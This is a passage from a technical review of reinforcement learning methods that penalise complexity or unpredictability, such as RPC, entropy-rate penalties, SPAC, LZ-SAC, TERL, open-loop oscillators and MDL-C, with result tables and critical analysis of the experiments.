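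A policy can take little information from its observations yet contain a lot about its training environments, or the reverse. An agent that has memorised the turns of one maze can run through it without looking, so its bitrate is zero, but it will fail in a different maze. An engineer could write the rule "lift the foot as high as the next stone" before seeing any training data. On rubble, that rule takes many bits from its observations, but it contains no information about the training environments and so cannot have overfitted to them.

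A correct application of the theorem would limit the information in the learned policy. The 12-bit threshold rule from the line with 1,000 positions can contain at most 12 bits of information about its training data. With 1,000 training environments, the theorem then limits the chance that the training return is off by more than 0.2 to 16%. This is weaker than the Occam bound, which allowed a margin of 0.08 with 95% confidence, because the theorem limits information only on average. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) improves on such bounds by using the information between each training example and the learned hypothesis, but RPC does not limit that information either.

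Without the lemma, one can still argue informally for RPC from the example of the lane-keeping car. But that argument depends on which bits the agent ignores, and limiting how many bits it uses does not ensure that it ignores the right ones.

### Penalising unpredictable surroundings directly

Jarne Ornia and colleagues penalise unpredictability in the states themselves, so that people and other robots can anticipate what a robot will do. Their agents maximise the return minus k times the entropy rate of the state trajectory, where k is the complexity weight.

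The entropy of the next state depends on the policy's action probabilities as well as on the current state, so a standard algorithm cannot treat it as an ordinary reward. This is why the researchers train with their substitute, which also conditions on the action:

e(s,a) = −Σ P(s′|s,a) log P(s′|s,a)

They prove that some deterministic policy minimises the average of this substitute, and that any deterministic policy which does so also minimises the true entropy rate. The argument is short. Averaged over a trajectory, the substitute is never higher than the true entropy rate, and for deterministic policies the two are equal. Let π* be a deterministic policy that minimises the substitute. For any other policy π,

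true rate of π* = substitute for π* ≤ substitute for π ≤ true rate of π

This guarantee applies only when the agent minimises unpredictability and ignores the reward. For the combined objective, Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove convergence to a local maximum, assuming a nearly correct model of the environment and a linear critic, though their experiments use neural networks. They also bound the error in the entropy that results from errors in the model. With 1,000 states and transition probabilities that are off by at most 0.01 in total, the bound is about 0.2 bits per step.

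For robots with continuous states, the algorithm trains a network to predict the next state and uses the logarithm of the squared prediction error as the penalty. A second critic estimates the future penalty. When an environment has deterministic transitions, the logarithm can fall towards minus infinity, so the implementation uses the squared error instead.

The first algorithm extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained ten agents at each setting and then ran them without random actions:

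| k | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: entropy rate | Ant: return | Ant: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 5,192 | 0.82 | 3,014 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 5,116 | 0.27 | 3,185 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 5,342 | 0.11 | 2,634 | −0.41 |
| 0.25 | 5,687 | −0.37 | 1,612 | −4.77 |
| 0.5 | 4,463 | −0.97 | 1,218 | −6.44 |

Entropy rates can be negative here because the states are continuous. HalfCheetah became more predictable without a clear loss of return up to k = 0.25, and its apparent gain in return is small compared with the standard deviations, which exceed 1,000. Ant lost more than half its return, but its episodes grew longer, from 808 to 986 steps on average. The standard Ant task gives 1 point for each step the agent stays upright, so the most predictable agents earned most of their return from staying upright.

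On a simulated motorway, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less per step, but fewer of their episodes ended early, so at k = 0.1 the return rose from 18.9 to 21.1. The penalty did not make agents cautious at a roundabout, where they kept up a constant high speed because this got them out of the roundabout, the main source of unpredictability, sooner. One of these agents earned 18.0 on average, compared with 29.3 for the best agent, and its episodes were about 30% shorter, which suggests more collisions.

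A second version, based on soft actor-critic, can be compared with RPC. At k = 1, it scored 6,173 on Ant, while RPC scored 2,085 with 2 bits and 5,640 with 5 bits. On HalfCheetah, it scored 11,134, about twice as much as RPC. RPC did better on Hopper, with 2,667 against 1,557. The new method had the lower entropy rate on all three. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the comparison only qualitative. To match the two methods' prediction models, they also fixed RPC's encoder so that it passed on the whole state, which removed RPC's ability to ignore irrelevant observations.

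### Noise under the two penalties

That ability matters most in a noisy environment. Suppose a light in a corridor flickers at random and the state includes whether it is on. The flicker adds 1 bit per step to the entropy rate, though it is irrelevant to the task. An RPC agent can leave the light out of its representation and walk past it without penalty. An agent with an entropy-rate penalty is penalized for every step near the light, so it will take a detour if it loses less reward that way than it would to the penalty. If the light were visible everywhere, the penalty would be the same on every route and would not affect which one the agent takes.

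Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested a kind of noise that does affect the task. In a grid world, the agent could cross a slippery area next to lava or take a dry path around it. In the slippery area, it had a 35% chance at each step of spinning to face a random direction, which adds at least 0.93 bits per step. PPO agents crossed the slippery area, while the penalised agents consistently went around. An RPC agent might do either, because it pays only for information that it uses:

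| Source of randomness | Cost under RPC | Cost under the entropy-rate penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flickering light, irrelevant to the task | None, once the encoder ignores it | 1 bit per step near the light |
| Slippery floor, agent corrects each slip | Information needed to detect slips | At least 0.93 bits per step |
| Slippery floor, agent carries on regardless | None | At least 0.93 bits per step |
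| Agent's own coin flips, on a dry floor | None | None, with the substitute |

These figures assume perfect models. In practice, both methods also penalise states that the model has not yet learned to predict.

### Prudence or missed reward

Whether it is prudent to avoid unpredictable states depends on what could happen there, which entropy does not measure. Suppose one door leads to a room worth 1, and another leads at random to one of two rooms, each worth 1.5. The second door adds 1 bit of entropy but no risk, since the reward is 1.5 either way. With an entropy penalty of more than 0.5 per bit, the agent chooses the first door and loses 0.5 in reward without avoiding any risk. RPC has the same problem if the two rooms require different actions, but if the same actions work in both, its encoder can give both rooms the same representation.

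An entropy penalty can also barely penalize a dangerous path. A path with a 1% chance of a disastrous fall has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so at 0.5 per bit the penalty is 0.04.

In another grid world, Jarne Ornia and colleagues let the agent switch off a moving obstacle before heading for the goal. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, or 0.95 if the agent had used the switch, and −1 for a collision. If every attempt ends at the goal or in a collision, using the switch gives a higher expected reward whenever the risk of collision without it is above 2.5%. The penalised agents consistently used the switch, while PPO agents tried to steer around the obstacle. Whether using the switch was prudent depends on the actual risk and on what the obstacle represents. The same penalty would also encourage a robot to switch off a machine that someone else was using.

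The best argument for avoiding unpredictable states is that it has benefits the training reward leaves out, such as making a robot easier for people to anticipate or helping it keep working when a sensor fails. Jarne Ornia and colleagues do not claim that low entropy rates are desirable in every application, and they do not report whether people find their agents easier to predict.

Avoiding unpredictable states can also interfere with learning. An unfamiliar state looks unpredictable because the model has little data about it, and if the agent stays away, the model never improves. Jarne Ornia and colleagues expect this problem to be small because early estimates of the penalty are too noisy to steer the agent consistently, but in their implementation they also let the agent train for a while before applying the penalty. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the agent seek out informative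 states while collecting data and minimise information only when optimising the policy.

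## Training agents to produce compressible actions

RPC limits the information an agent takes in. Saanum and colleagues instead penalise the agent for actions that do not fit the pattern of its earlier actions. Their two algorithms, soft predictable actor-critic (SPAC) and Lempel–Ziv soft actor-critic (LZ-SAC), extend soft actor-critic (SAC) and differ in how they measure the fit. SPAC trains a transformer to predict the next action from past ones. LZ-SAC uses the compression program LZ4 and penalises each new action by the length it adds to the compressed sequence.

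Saanum and colleagues illustrate the idea on a grid where the shortest path to the goal alternates between up and right. After training, SAC took several different paths. MIRACLE, which learns only how often each action occurs overall, went up first and then right. Agents with sequence priors tended to take the alternating path.

### One update of SPAC

The complexity cost of an action in SPAC is

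log π(a|s) − log φ(a | past actions)

where φ is the transformer's prediction. Suppose the policy gives the chosen command a probability density of 2. If the transformer gave it a density of 0.1, the cost is ln 20, or about 3.0, and at α = 0.1 the agent loses 0.30 of reward. If the transformer gave it a density of 4, the cost is negative and the agent gains 0.07.

The transformer is small, with two layers, and uses at most the last 20 actions. One round of training goes as follows:

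1. The algorithm draws 128 transitions from the replay pool, each with the actions that led up to it. It varies the length of this history at random, between 5 and 20 actions, so that the agent can also learn from the beginnings of episodes.
2. For each next state s′, it samples a fresh action a′ from the policy and moves the critics towards r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α(log π(a′|s′) − log φ(a′ | past actions))].
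3. On every second step, it also samples a fresh action for the current state s and adjusts the actor to lower α(log π − log φ) − Q. The same loss trains the transformer, which learns to give the policy's actions a higher probability.

Because the transformer is differentiable, the actor can learn in step 3 which direction to move each command to make it more predictable. Saanum and colleagues point out that the agent can also lower its penalty less directly. It can steer towards states where its actions will be easy to predict, for example by moving back and forth between two postures. It can also signal what it is about to do, perhaps with a small twitch before each change of gait.

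One difficulty is that the policy and the transformer keep adapting to each other, so the penalised reward changes throughout training. Early on, the transformer predicts all of the agent's actions badly, so the penalty barely distinguishes simple behaviour from complex behaviour.

### Replacing the transformer with a compressor

LZ-SAC uses LZ4, a compression algorithm that needs no training. It multiplies each past command by 100, rounds it down and joins the results into one list. It compresses this list, then appends the new action and compresses it again. The difference between the two compressed lengths replaces −log φ in the penalty. Because LZ4 is fast, the history can be much longer than SPAC's, up to 40% of an episode on most tasks. In the cheetah-running task, where an episode has 250 decisions, that is 100 actions.

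In SPAC, both terms of the penalty are log densities, so their average has a meaning in information theory. LZ-SAC adds a log density to a file length. These have different units, so the balance between them depends on the file format and the number of motors. For the cheetah, which has six motors, an action takes 24 bytes uncompressed if each rounded command is stored as a 32-bit number. At α = 0.1, an action that did not compress at all would reduce the reward by 2.4, while the task gives a reward of at most 4 over the four time steps during which the agent holds that action. An action that continues an earlier pattern adds almost no penalty. In later experiments with camera images, Saanum and colleagues halved the compression term, which slightly improved performance.

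A compressor also provides no gradient. Moving a command from 0.503 to 0.504 leaves its rounded value at 50, so the compressed length stays the same. Crossing a rounding boundary either changes the length abruptly or leaves it unchanged. The compression term in the actor's loss therefore acts as a constant under gradient descent.

LZ4 can therefore influence the actor only through the critics, which are neural networks whose estimates vary smoothly with the action. If commands near 0.5 in a certain posture have tended to lead to sequences that compress well, the critics' estimates rise around 0.5, and gradient updates move the actor's commands toward that value.

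The critic target in the appendix includes a penalty for the next action, a′, but not for the action whose value it updates. If the code follows that formula, the LZ-SAC actor gets no signal about the penalty for its current action, only about how that action affects later penalties. This may be enough for the actor to learn a rhythm, since breaking a pattern can also increase the penalties for the actions that follow. In SPAC, the actor receives a signal about the current action's penalty through the transformer.

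### A penalty on history and a critic without one

The penalty depends on past actions, and the main text defines the critics' value as a function of the action history. But the critics in the appendix take only the current state and action as input, and the policy doesn't receive past actions either. Suppose a robot reaches the same posture once in the middle of a steady walk and once after stumbling. The same next step gets a larger penalty after the stumble than during the steady walk. A critic without the action history can only learn the average over the cases in the replay pool.

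Saanum and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried to fix it by adding a recurrent network's summary of past actions to LZ-SAC's state. On three tasks, the resulting policies differed only slightly from those trained without the summary, probably because joint angles and velocities already show where a walking robot is in its stride. The result may not carry over to tasks where the state contains little information about the past. On the flat ground from earlier sections, for example, the state records only the terrain, so a policy without memory cannot alternate its legs.

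### Returns on eight control tasks

Saanum and colleagues trained each agent for one million time steps on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five random seeds per task. Five tasks involved running, walking, hopping or standing. The other three involved making a fish swim to a target, reaching a point with an arm, and swinging a two-link pendulum upright. The agents acted without random noise in the test episodes.

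LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, MIRACLE and RPC in most tasks and often finished with a higher return. At worst it matched SAC. SPAC did well on the fish and pendulum tasks but reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return in the hopper, cheetah and walker domains.

Two further experiments tested why LZ-SAC did better. In the first, halving SAC's incentive for randomness did not close the gap and often lowered SAC's returns, which suggests that LZ-SAC did not do better simply by acting less randomly. The second varied the rounding on three tasks. Rounding to two decimal places worked best, and LZ-SAC lost its advantage when the rounding was so coarse that all sequences looked alike or so fine that none compressed. This second experiment is the strongest evidence that compressibility itself helped, although it used only three seeds and 300,000 steps.

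The main comparison makes it hard to tell how much the sequence prior contributes. In the walker and hopper domains, Saanum and colleagues tried action repeats of 2, 4 and 8 and kept whichever performed best. In the hopper, every agent held each action for eight time steps. All the agents' movements were therefore somewhat regular before any sequence prior took effect. SPAC used a longer repeat on the walker-running task, so its smoother behaviour there is not entirely due to the transformer.

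SPAC's low returns may come from learning the policy and the prior together. When Saanum and colleagues trained transformers on the actions of fully trained LZ-SAC agents and then froze the transformers, SPAC learned faster and reached higher returns. But a transformer trained this way already encodes much about how to solve the task. Saanum and colleagues note the link to behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns by imitation.

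### Return per bit and observation noise

SPAC had the highest return per bit on five of the eight tasks, LZ-SAC on two and SAC on one. The bits here are the entropy of single actions, pooled over many episodes, so this score does not measure the repetition and rhythm that SPAC and LZ-SAC are meant to encourage.

The metric reflects how few different commands an agent uses. SPAC held some motors at a constant value and switched others between two extremes. A motor that switches between two levels contributes at most 1 bit, compared with 7.6 bits for one that uses all 200 levels equally often.

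Dividing return by bits also favours low-return agents if their actions are uniform enough. An agent that earns 75% of another's return with half the bits scores 1.5 times as high. An agent that never changed its action would use zero bits, so any positive return would give it an infinite score.

Saanum and colleagues repeated the measurement with randomness left in the policies, but the published paper is inconsistent about the results. SPAC is the most efficient according to the appendix text, while LZ-SAC ranks first in most tasks according to the caption of the corresponding figure.

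The noise test is also hard to interpret. Saanum and colleagues added random noise to the observations in seven tasks, and LZ-SAC had the highest average return both without noise and at every noise level. Under the strongest noise, LZ-SAC kept 20% of its noise-free return and SAC kept 17%. In the preprint, the figures were 28% for LZ-SAC and 30% for SAC. Because the order reversed between versions, these figures do not show that LZ-SAC loses a smaller share of its return than SAC does. MIRACLE and SPAC lost smaller shares than LZ-SAC, but their noise-free returns were lower.

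On these results, LZ-SAC is the best of these agents for a noisy task, because absolute return matters more than the share when choosing an agent. The evidence that compressible behaviour makes an agent robust is weak, because the share matters more for that claim.

### Acting without observations

If an agent's actions follow a pattern, the sequence prior should be able to continue them. To test this, Saanum and colleagues let each agent act normally for 15 actions and then generated the rest of the episode from its prior, without any new observations. LZ4 does not produce actions, so for it they sampled from a grid of possible commands and favoured those that added least to the compressed length.

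The transformer generally did best. LZ4 came close on the cheetah-running and walker-running tasks, although its only information about running came from the 15 opening actions. On the fish task, uniformly random actions produced more reward than the transformer's until Saanum and colleagues lengthened the opening to 25 actions.

The priors of SAC and MIRACLE have no memory, so they could not have continued a rhythm whatever their policies had learned. The comparison therefore shows that remembering past actions is useful for open-loop control, but not that training with a sequence prior made the policies' actions easier to continue. Testing that would require training a transformer on SAC's actions too and measuring how well it continued them.

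### Trajectory entropy reinforcement learning

You and colleagues (2025), who criticise predictors like SPAC's for ignoring the states, propose an algorithm called trajectory entropy reinforcement learning (TERL), which also extends SAC. An encoder turns each state into a representation z of 30 numbers, and the policy chooses actions from z. A second network predicts each action from the representations before and after it and from the previous action. The penalised reward is

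r + α log q(aₜ | zₜ, zₜ₊₁, aₜ₋₁)

so the agent earns more when this network, q, predicts its action well. At each update, the algorithm computes the penalised reward for stored transitions and trains the critics on it. It then adjusts the policy, encoder and predictor together. TERL charges for the current action in the critic target and needs only one past action, so it largely avoids SPAC's problem with history.

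You and colleagues compared TERL with LZ-SAC, RPC and SAC on six walking, running and standing tasks, with 20 seeds each. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and the RPC column gives their own reimplementation:

| Task | Motors | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 19 | 137 ± 19 | 26 ± 5 | 5 ± 1 | 85 ± 17 |
| Hopper Stand | 4 | 920 ± 19 | 568 ± 96 | 593 ± 88 | 683 ± 114 |
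| Walker Walk | 6 | 972 ± 2 | 940 ± 21 | 939 ± 26 | 962 ± 7 |
| Cheetah Run | 6 | 842 ± 31 | 772 ± 57 | 787 ± 17 | 811 ± 36 |
| Humanoid Walk | 21 | 479 ± 52 | 53 ± 48 | 1 ± 0 | 317 ± 93 |
| Quadruped Walk | 12 | 918 ± 26 | 842 ± 77 | 595 ± 110 | 738 ± 93 |

This is the closest thing to an independent replication of LZ-SAC, and LZ-SAC did worse than SAC on all six tasks. Saanum and colleagues had also included three of these tasks (Hopper Stand, Cheetah Run and Quadruped Walk) among their eight. The confidence intervals overlap on those three, so the results there neither confirm LZ-SAC's advantage nor show that LZ-SAC is worse.

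The collapse on the two humanoids may be due to LZ-SAC's penalty, which grows with the number of motors. With 21 motors and 32-bit storage, an action that did not compress would incur a penalty of 8.4 at α = 0.1, far more than the reward for a step of walking. Saanum and colleagues lowered α to 0.02 for their quadruped. You and colleagues chose TERL's weight by testing two values on these same tasks, but list no weight for LZ-SAC. They also did not run SPAC, so their criticism of its predictor remains untested.

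For robustness, You and colleagues changed the robots' weight and added noise to actions or observations. TERL had the highest average return under most of these disturbances, but it also started highest. Percentages of normal return tell a more modest story:

| Disturbance | TERL | RPC | LZ-SAC | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the weight | 75.5% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
| One and a half times the weight | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
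| Strongest action noise | 90.1% | 90.7% | 68.4% | 89.1% |
| Strongest observation noise | 78.8% | 79.9% | 73.1% | 77.7% |

TERL kept 6 to 7 percentage points more of its performance than SAC when the weight changed a lot. Under the strongest noise, it kept only about 1 point more than SAC, and RPC did slightly better than both.

TERL's trajectories also compressed to the smallest files, and its walking gait looked the most regular. On the Walker task, SAC's gait was erratic even though its return was almost as high as TERL's, so high returns alone do not produce regularity.

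### What TERL's penalty measures

For a deterministic policy, TERL's penalty depends only on its predictor's errors, so the penalty is low for behaviour that the predictor can learn quickly.

The penalty could still favour a steady gait, because a robot that repeats the same stride passes through a small set of states many times, so the predictor is trained often on each. But the penalty doesn't directly reward repetition. A robot that responds to irregular rubble by a smooth rule could incur an equally low penalty.

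During training, TERL's policies are partly random. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) explains that SAC keeps the policy's entropy close to a target, which by default is minus the number of motors. In nats, this target corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 in each motor's action, on a scale from −1 to 1. TERL adjusts SAC's temperature in the same way. If it uses the default target, this adjustment pushes the entropy back up whenever the penalty lowers it. Researchers usually test SAC without this randomness, as Haarnoja and colleagues did by using the average action.

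Because the predictor also receives the next representation, the agent can reduce its penalty by favouring actions with visible effects. For example, the next state shows how hard a robot's motor worked if its leg swung freely, but if the leg was pressing against a wall, many different commands would have led to the same next state, and the predictor can't determine which one was used.

The penalty also seems too small to explain, by itself, TERL's 180-point lead over SAC on the quadruped task. You et al. set its weight α to 0.00001 on five tasks and 0.0001 on Walker Walk. If the predictions for the quadruped became worse by 10 nats for each of its 12 motors, which is a large change, the agent would lose 0.0012 of reward per step, or 1.2 points in a 1,000-step episode. Penalties could be much larger if the predictor assigned extremely low probability to the actions the agent took.

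You et al.'s own test of α supports the same conclusion. They measured the compressed size of trajectories on Walker Walk at three values of α. Raising α from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduced the size by 2%, and the size fell by half only at 0.01. The values that produced the high returns are therefore in a range where the penalty had little measurable effect on compressibility, at least on this task.

The encoder might explain part of TERL's advantage. The TERL paper describes SAC as TERL with α = 0, but TERL has an encoder in front of its policy and ordinary SAC does not. Running TERL with the encoder and α = 0 would separate the encoder's effect from the effect of α, but the paper did not test that setting.

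### Building the rhythm in

An engineer who already knows that a task needs a rhythm can write one into the policy. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint of a simulated robot its own oscillator, which sets the joint's target position at time t:

target = a · sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here a is the size of the swing, b its centre, and φ the joint's position in the cycle relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative. All joints share these two speeds. The oscillators use no observations, so Raffin and colleagues could compute the whole episode's targets in advance.

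They used CMA-ES to find good parameters. This search method tries a batch of settings, compares their total returns and moves towards the better ones. It needs no gradients or critic, so a reward that depends on the entire action sequence would not cause the difficulties that LZ-SAC has.

Raffin and colleagues gave the oscillators and SAC one million steps each on five standard tasks, with ten seeds:

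| Task | Oscillators | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 10,538 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 4,039 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 3,192 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 240 |

The oscillators earned between 23% and 47% of SAC's return on four tasks and beat SAC on Swimmer. Raffin and colleagues call the oscillators' performance comparable to PPO's, but in their runs PPO reached a return of only 1,770 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,192 in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' experiments. Training the oscillators took two minutes on a CPU, while training SAC took 80 minutes on a CPU or 30 with a GPU.

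Some tasks did not need every part of the oscillator. A single speed was enough for Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, while Hopper's return fell from 1,241 to 986 without the second speed. Swimmer depended on the phase differences between joints, and its return dropped from 356 to −82 when all joints moved in step.

These policies have short written descriptions, which SPAC, LZ-SAC and TERL are not designed to produce. A robot policy with 25 parameters of 32 bits each takes 800 bits to describe, so with 1,000 training environments the Occam bound's allowance is 0.53. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits would reduce the allowance to 0.27.

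Faulty sensors do not affect the oscillators, because they use no sensors. SAC's return fell quickly when Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor or fixed its reading at a wrong value. SAC hardly needed that sensor, though, and when they trained it with noise on the sensor, it learned to ignore the readings and coped much better. Varying the training conditions can thus provide some of the same protection without giving up feedback. The oscillators did worse when pushed in random directions, because they cannot react to being knocked off balance.

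In a simulation of a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints, SAC ran at 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators at 0.55. On the real robot, SAC's speed fell to 0.04 metres per second and the oscillators' to 0.36, which was the fastest walk recorded for that machine. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked only in the simulator.

Raffin and colleagues deliberately left out randomised physics and rewards for smoothness, the usual ways of preparing a policy for a real robot. The experiment shows that a built-in rhythm can replace some of that preparation. It does not show that learned feedback policies cannot transfer to a real robot. In the simulated tasks, the method is open-loop only if the low-level controller counts as part of the environment, as Raffin and colleagues treat it, because that controller reads the joint angles and speeds to turn target positions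 into motor torques.

As SPAC and LZ-SAC show, a compressible action sequence need not be smooth. A motor that switches between full power forwards and backwards produces a sequence of only two symbols, which LZ4 compresses well. Saanum and colleagues give such two-valued control as an example of a compressible sequence, and SPAC drifted towards this kind of control. Raffin and colleagues list two-valued control among the faults of deep reinforcement learning that make policies hard to use on real machines. To spare the motors, an engineer would also need to penalise abrupt changes.

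### Outside locomotion

Walking and running are rhythmic, so they favour an agent that prefers repetitive actions. Saanum and colleagues also trained LZ-SAC on three tasks from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which movements rarely repeat. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and succeeded more often, often using a single smooth movement where SAC used several. The prior may have helped because a command that stays the same also compresses well.

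Saanum and colleagues compared LZ-SAC with SAC and two methods that learn image representations, training each for 100,000 steps on six tasks with camera images. LZ-SAC averaged 601 points, CURL, the better of the two representation methods, 560, and SAC 546. LZ-SAC came first on three tasks. But on Cheetah Run, which has the most obvious rhythm of the six, it scored 307 and SAC scored 396. If LZ-SAC's benefit came mainly from periodic movement, we would expect it to beat SAC on this task.

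Predictability also matters in robot policies that, like language models, predict each token from the ones before it, with the tokens encoding short stretches of movement. *Beyond Reconstruction Error* (2026) compares ways of encoding movements as tokens. An encoding based on the discrete cosine transform, which describes a movement as a sum of waves, reproduced the original movements less accurately than another encoding. But its tokens were easier to predict, with 0.75 bits less entropy per position, and the policy's prediction loss was lower, at 3.419 nats per token compared with 3.513. Here the designer makes actions more predictable by changing how they are encoded, without penalising the agent.

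Some tasks call for unpredictable behaviour. You et al. give poker as an example, where a player whose actions follow a pattern is easy to exploit.

A penalty on complexity can also lead an agent to do nothing. REUSERL, the method in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026), applies a description-length signal only to successful trajectories during training, so an agent cannot improve its score by giving up on the task. The signal is based on reusable skills, so a sequence with no internal repetition can still count as simple if the agent has used its parts before.

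## Reusing skills and default behaviours across episodes and tasks

LZ-SAC compares each action only with earlier actions in the same episode. If a robot opens one door per episode, in the same way every time, the compressor cannot use the repetition, and the agent gets the full complexity penalty in every episode. SPAC's transformer trains on many episodes and can learn such a routine, but SPAC does not penalise the complexity of the transformer itself. A two-part code counts the bits needed to describe a dictionary of skills or a default policy once, then adds the bits needed to describe each episode, which are fewer when the episode uses that dictionary or policy.

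### How many uses repay a dictionary entry

Suppose an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, so naming a move takes 2 bits. It often walks round a table by going up, right, right and down, which takes 8 bits to write out. A designer could add this routine to the dictionary, which so far holds only the four single moves. If entries can have one to four moves, the code in *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* uses 2 bits to state the new entry's length and 2 bits for each of its moves, or 10 bits in total. Naming the routine then takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, which saves 5.68 bits per use.

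The longer dictionary also makes every other move more expensive, because picking one of five entries takes 2.32 bits instead of 2. How soon the routine repays its 10 bits therefore depends on how many other moves the agent makes for each use:

| Other moves per use | Bits without the entry | Bits with the entry | Uses that repay the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 8 | 24 | 20.9 | 4 |
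| 16 | 40 | 39.5 | 19 |
| 20 | 48 | 48.8 | Never |

When there are 18 or more other moves for each use of the entry, adding the entry never shortens the total description. A code that gives shorter codewords to more common entries would reduce this effect.

A default policy replaces the list of entries with probabilities. The total description length includes the bits that describe the default policy once, plus the KL divergence at each step between the agent's action probabilities and the default policy's. If the default policy gives the right move a probability of 0.9, making that move with certainty adds 0.15 bits instead of 2. These savings would offset a 1,000-bit description of the default policy after about 540 such moves. MIRACLE's learned action frequencies are also a default policy, but they do not depend on the state.

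### Minimum description length control

Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, use a default policy to carry experience from one task to the next. Their method, MDL-C, has two networks. The control policy π chooses every action. The default policy π₀ never acts, and it affects behaviour only because the control policy pays a KL divergence for leaving it. The full objective is

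return − α · KL(π ‖ π₀) − α₀ · KL(q ‖ p)

where the last term is the price of the default policy's own complexity. For each new task, the algorithm does the following:

1. It trains the control policy on the task, with the penalty for leaving the default policy.
2. It stores a sample of states with the control policy's action probabilities in each.
3. It retrains the default policy to match the stored probabilities from all tasks so far, with the penalty on complexity.

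Early in a new task, when the control policy rarely earns a reward, the penalty pulls it towards behaviour that worked before. This helps only if the default policy has learned what the tasks have in common. After one or two tasks, a default policy with no limit on its complexity could copy their solutions exactly and steer the agent towards old goals.

The algorithm penalises complexity through variational dropout, which adds noise to each weight w of the default network:

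w = m(1 + sε)

Here m is the weight's learned average, s is its learned noise level and ε is a fresh draw from a standard bell curve. The resulting distribution of weights is q, and p is a fixed prior that treats all orders of magnitude alike. A noisier weight holds less information, so KL(q ‖ p) falls as s rises. When s is small, halving it adds about one bit to KL(q ‖ p). As a result, only weights that noticeably improve the network's match with the control policy keep precise values.

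This prior also has a statistical justification. Suppose the best policies for related tasks have parameters that cluster together, and the agent has solved one task from a cluster. If squared distances within the cluster are a fifth of those across all tasks, the best estimate of the cluster's centre is 80% of the solved task's parameters. If the tasks don't cluster, the best estimate is zero, and the agent should carry nothing over. The agent doesn't know the ratio of these squared distances in advance, so Moskovitz and colleagues put a prior on it that favours tight clusters, which yields the prior for variational dropout. Neural networks often violate the assumption that related tasks have solutions with similar parameters, since swapping two hidden units rearranges the weights without changing the behaviour.

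### Learning new tasks from a familiar domain

In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested MDL-C on an 11-by-11 grid divided into four rooms. For 40,000 episodes, the goals lay on alternate squares, like the squares of one colour on a chessboard. The goals then moved to the remaining squares. MDL-C found a shortest path to a new goal in fewer attempts than the same agent without the complexity penalty.

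In the second test, a simulated two-legged robot learned to stand, walk and run, one task at a time in random order, for 250,000 steps each. MDL-C mastered running sooner when it had practised the other tasks first, and it also did so sooner than an agent without the complexity penalty. The comparison agent in both tests also had a default policy, so the difference is evidence that simplicity in particular helps, and not just having a default.

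However, the agents kept training in the new tasks. Moskovitz and colleagues define generalisation as learning a new task faster because of earlier ones, whereas Kirk and colleagues' definition allows no further learning. The new goals were also in the same four rooms, so the agents already knew the layout.

On the grid, the default policy learned to ignore the goal's position, although it received that input just as the control policy did. A rule that doesn't use the position is simpler and can serve every goal. Designers of earlier methods had to hide such inputs from the default policy by hand.

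One weakness is that these experiments average the penalty over all weights, whereas a true two-part code would sum it. The default policy is therefore penalised for only a tiny fraction of its description length. Moskovitz and colleagues also report that the combined loss of the two policies is lowest when the complexity penalty has a coefficient of 1. Training with that coefficient minimises this same sum, so the result confirms that the training worked but is not separate evidence for the theory.

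### A simulated Stroop task

Moskovitz and colleagues use MDL-C mainly to explain why people have both habits and deliberate control. One of their simulations is of the Stroop task, in which people see the name of a colour printed in coloured ink and must either read the word or name the ink's colour. Naming the ink's colour takes longer when it conflicts with the word, as when "red" is printed in blue.

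The simulated version has two colours. The agent must read the word on 80% of trials and name the ink colour on the rest. Reading the word is always correct on the reading trials, and it is also correct on the half of the naming trials where word and ink match, so it gives the right answer 90% of the time. The default policy learned to read the word and ignore both the ink and the instruction. The control policy had to override it only on the remaining 10% of trials. The KL divergence between the two policies was highest on those trials, and the agent's simulated reaction times were longest there, as people's are.

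Whether a behaviour is automatic depends on practice. In a related simulation, the agent at first named colours more automatically than shapes, but long practice with shapes reversed this, as an earlier experiment had found in people. The simulations reproduce such qualitative patterns, but Moskovitz and colleagues did not fit the model to human data.

They also trained an agent on words without ink and ink without words, then showed it conflicting pairs with no further training. The agent answered correctly on the vast majority of trials and did significantly better than a network without MDL-C's penalties. This result meets the stricter definition of generalisation, but the task has only a handful of possible inputs.

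### Finding skills in recorded behaviour

Building a dictionary of skills requires deciding where one skill ends and the next begins. *Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces LOVE, a method that learns skills from recorded trajectories without rewards. "Option" is an older name for a skill with a rule for when to stop. LOVE trains one network to choose actions given the current skill and state, another to decide when the skill ends, and a third to label the recorded behaviour with skills.

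Earlier methods looked for skills that made the recorded actions as probable as possible. Jiang and colleagues point out that this does not settle the matter. One skill per action reproduces the records perfectly, and so does one skill per trajectory, but neither helps with a new task. LOVE therefore keeps the accuracy above a set level and minimises the length of the message that names the skills:

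code length = average number of skills per trajectory × entropy of the skills

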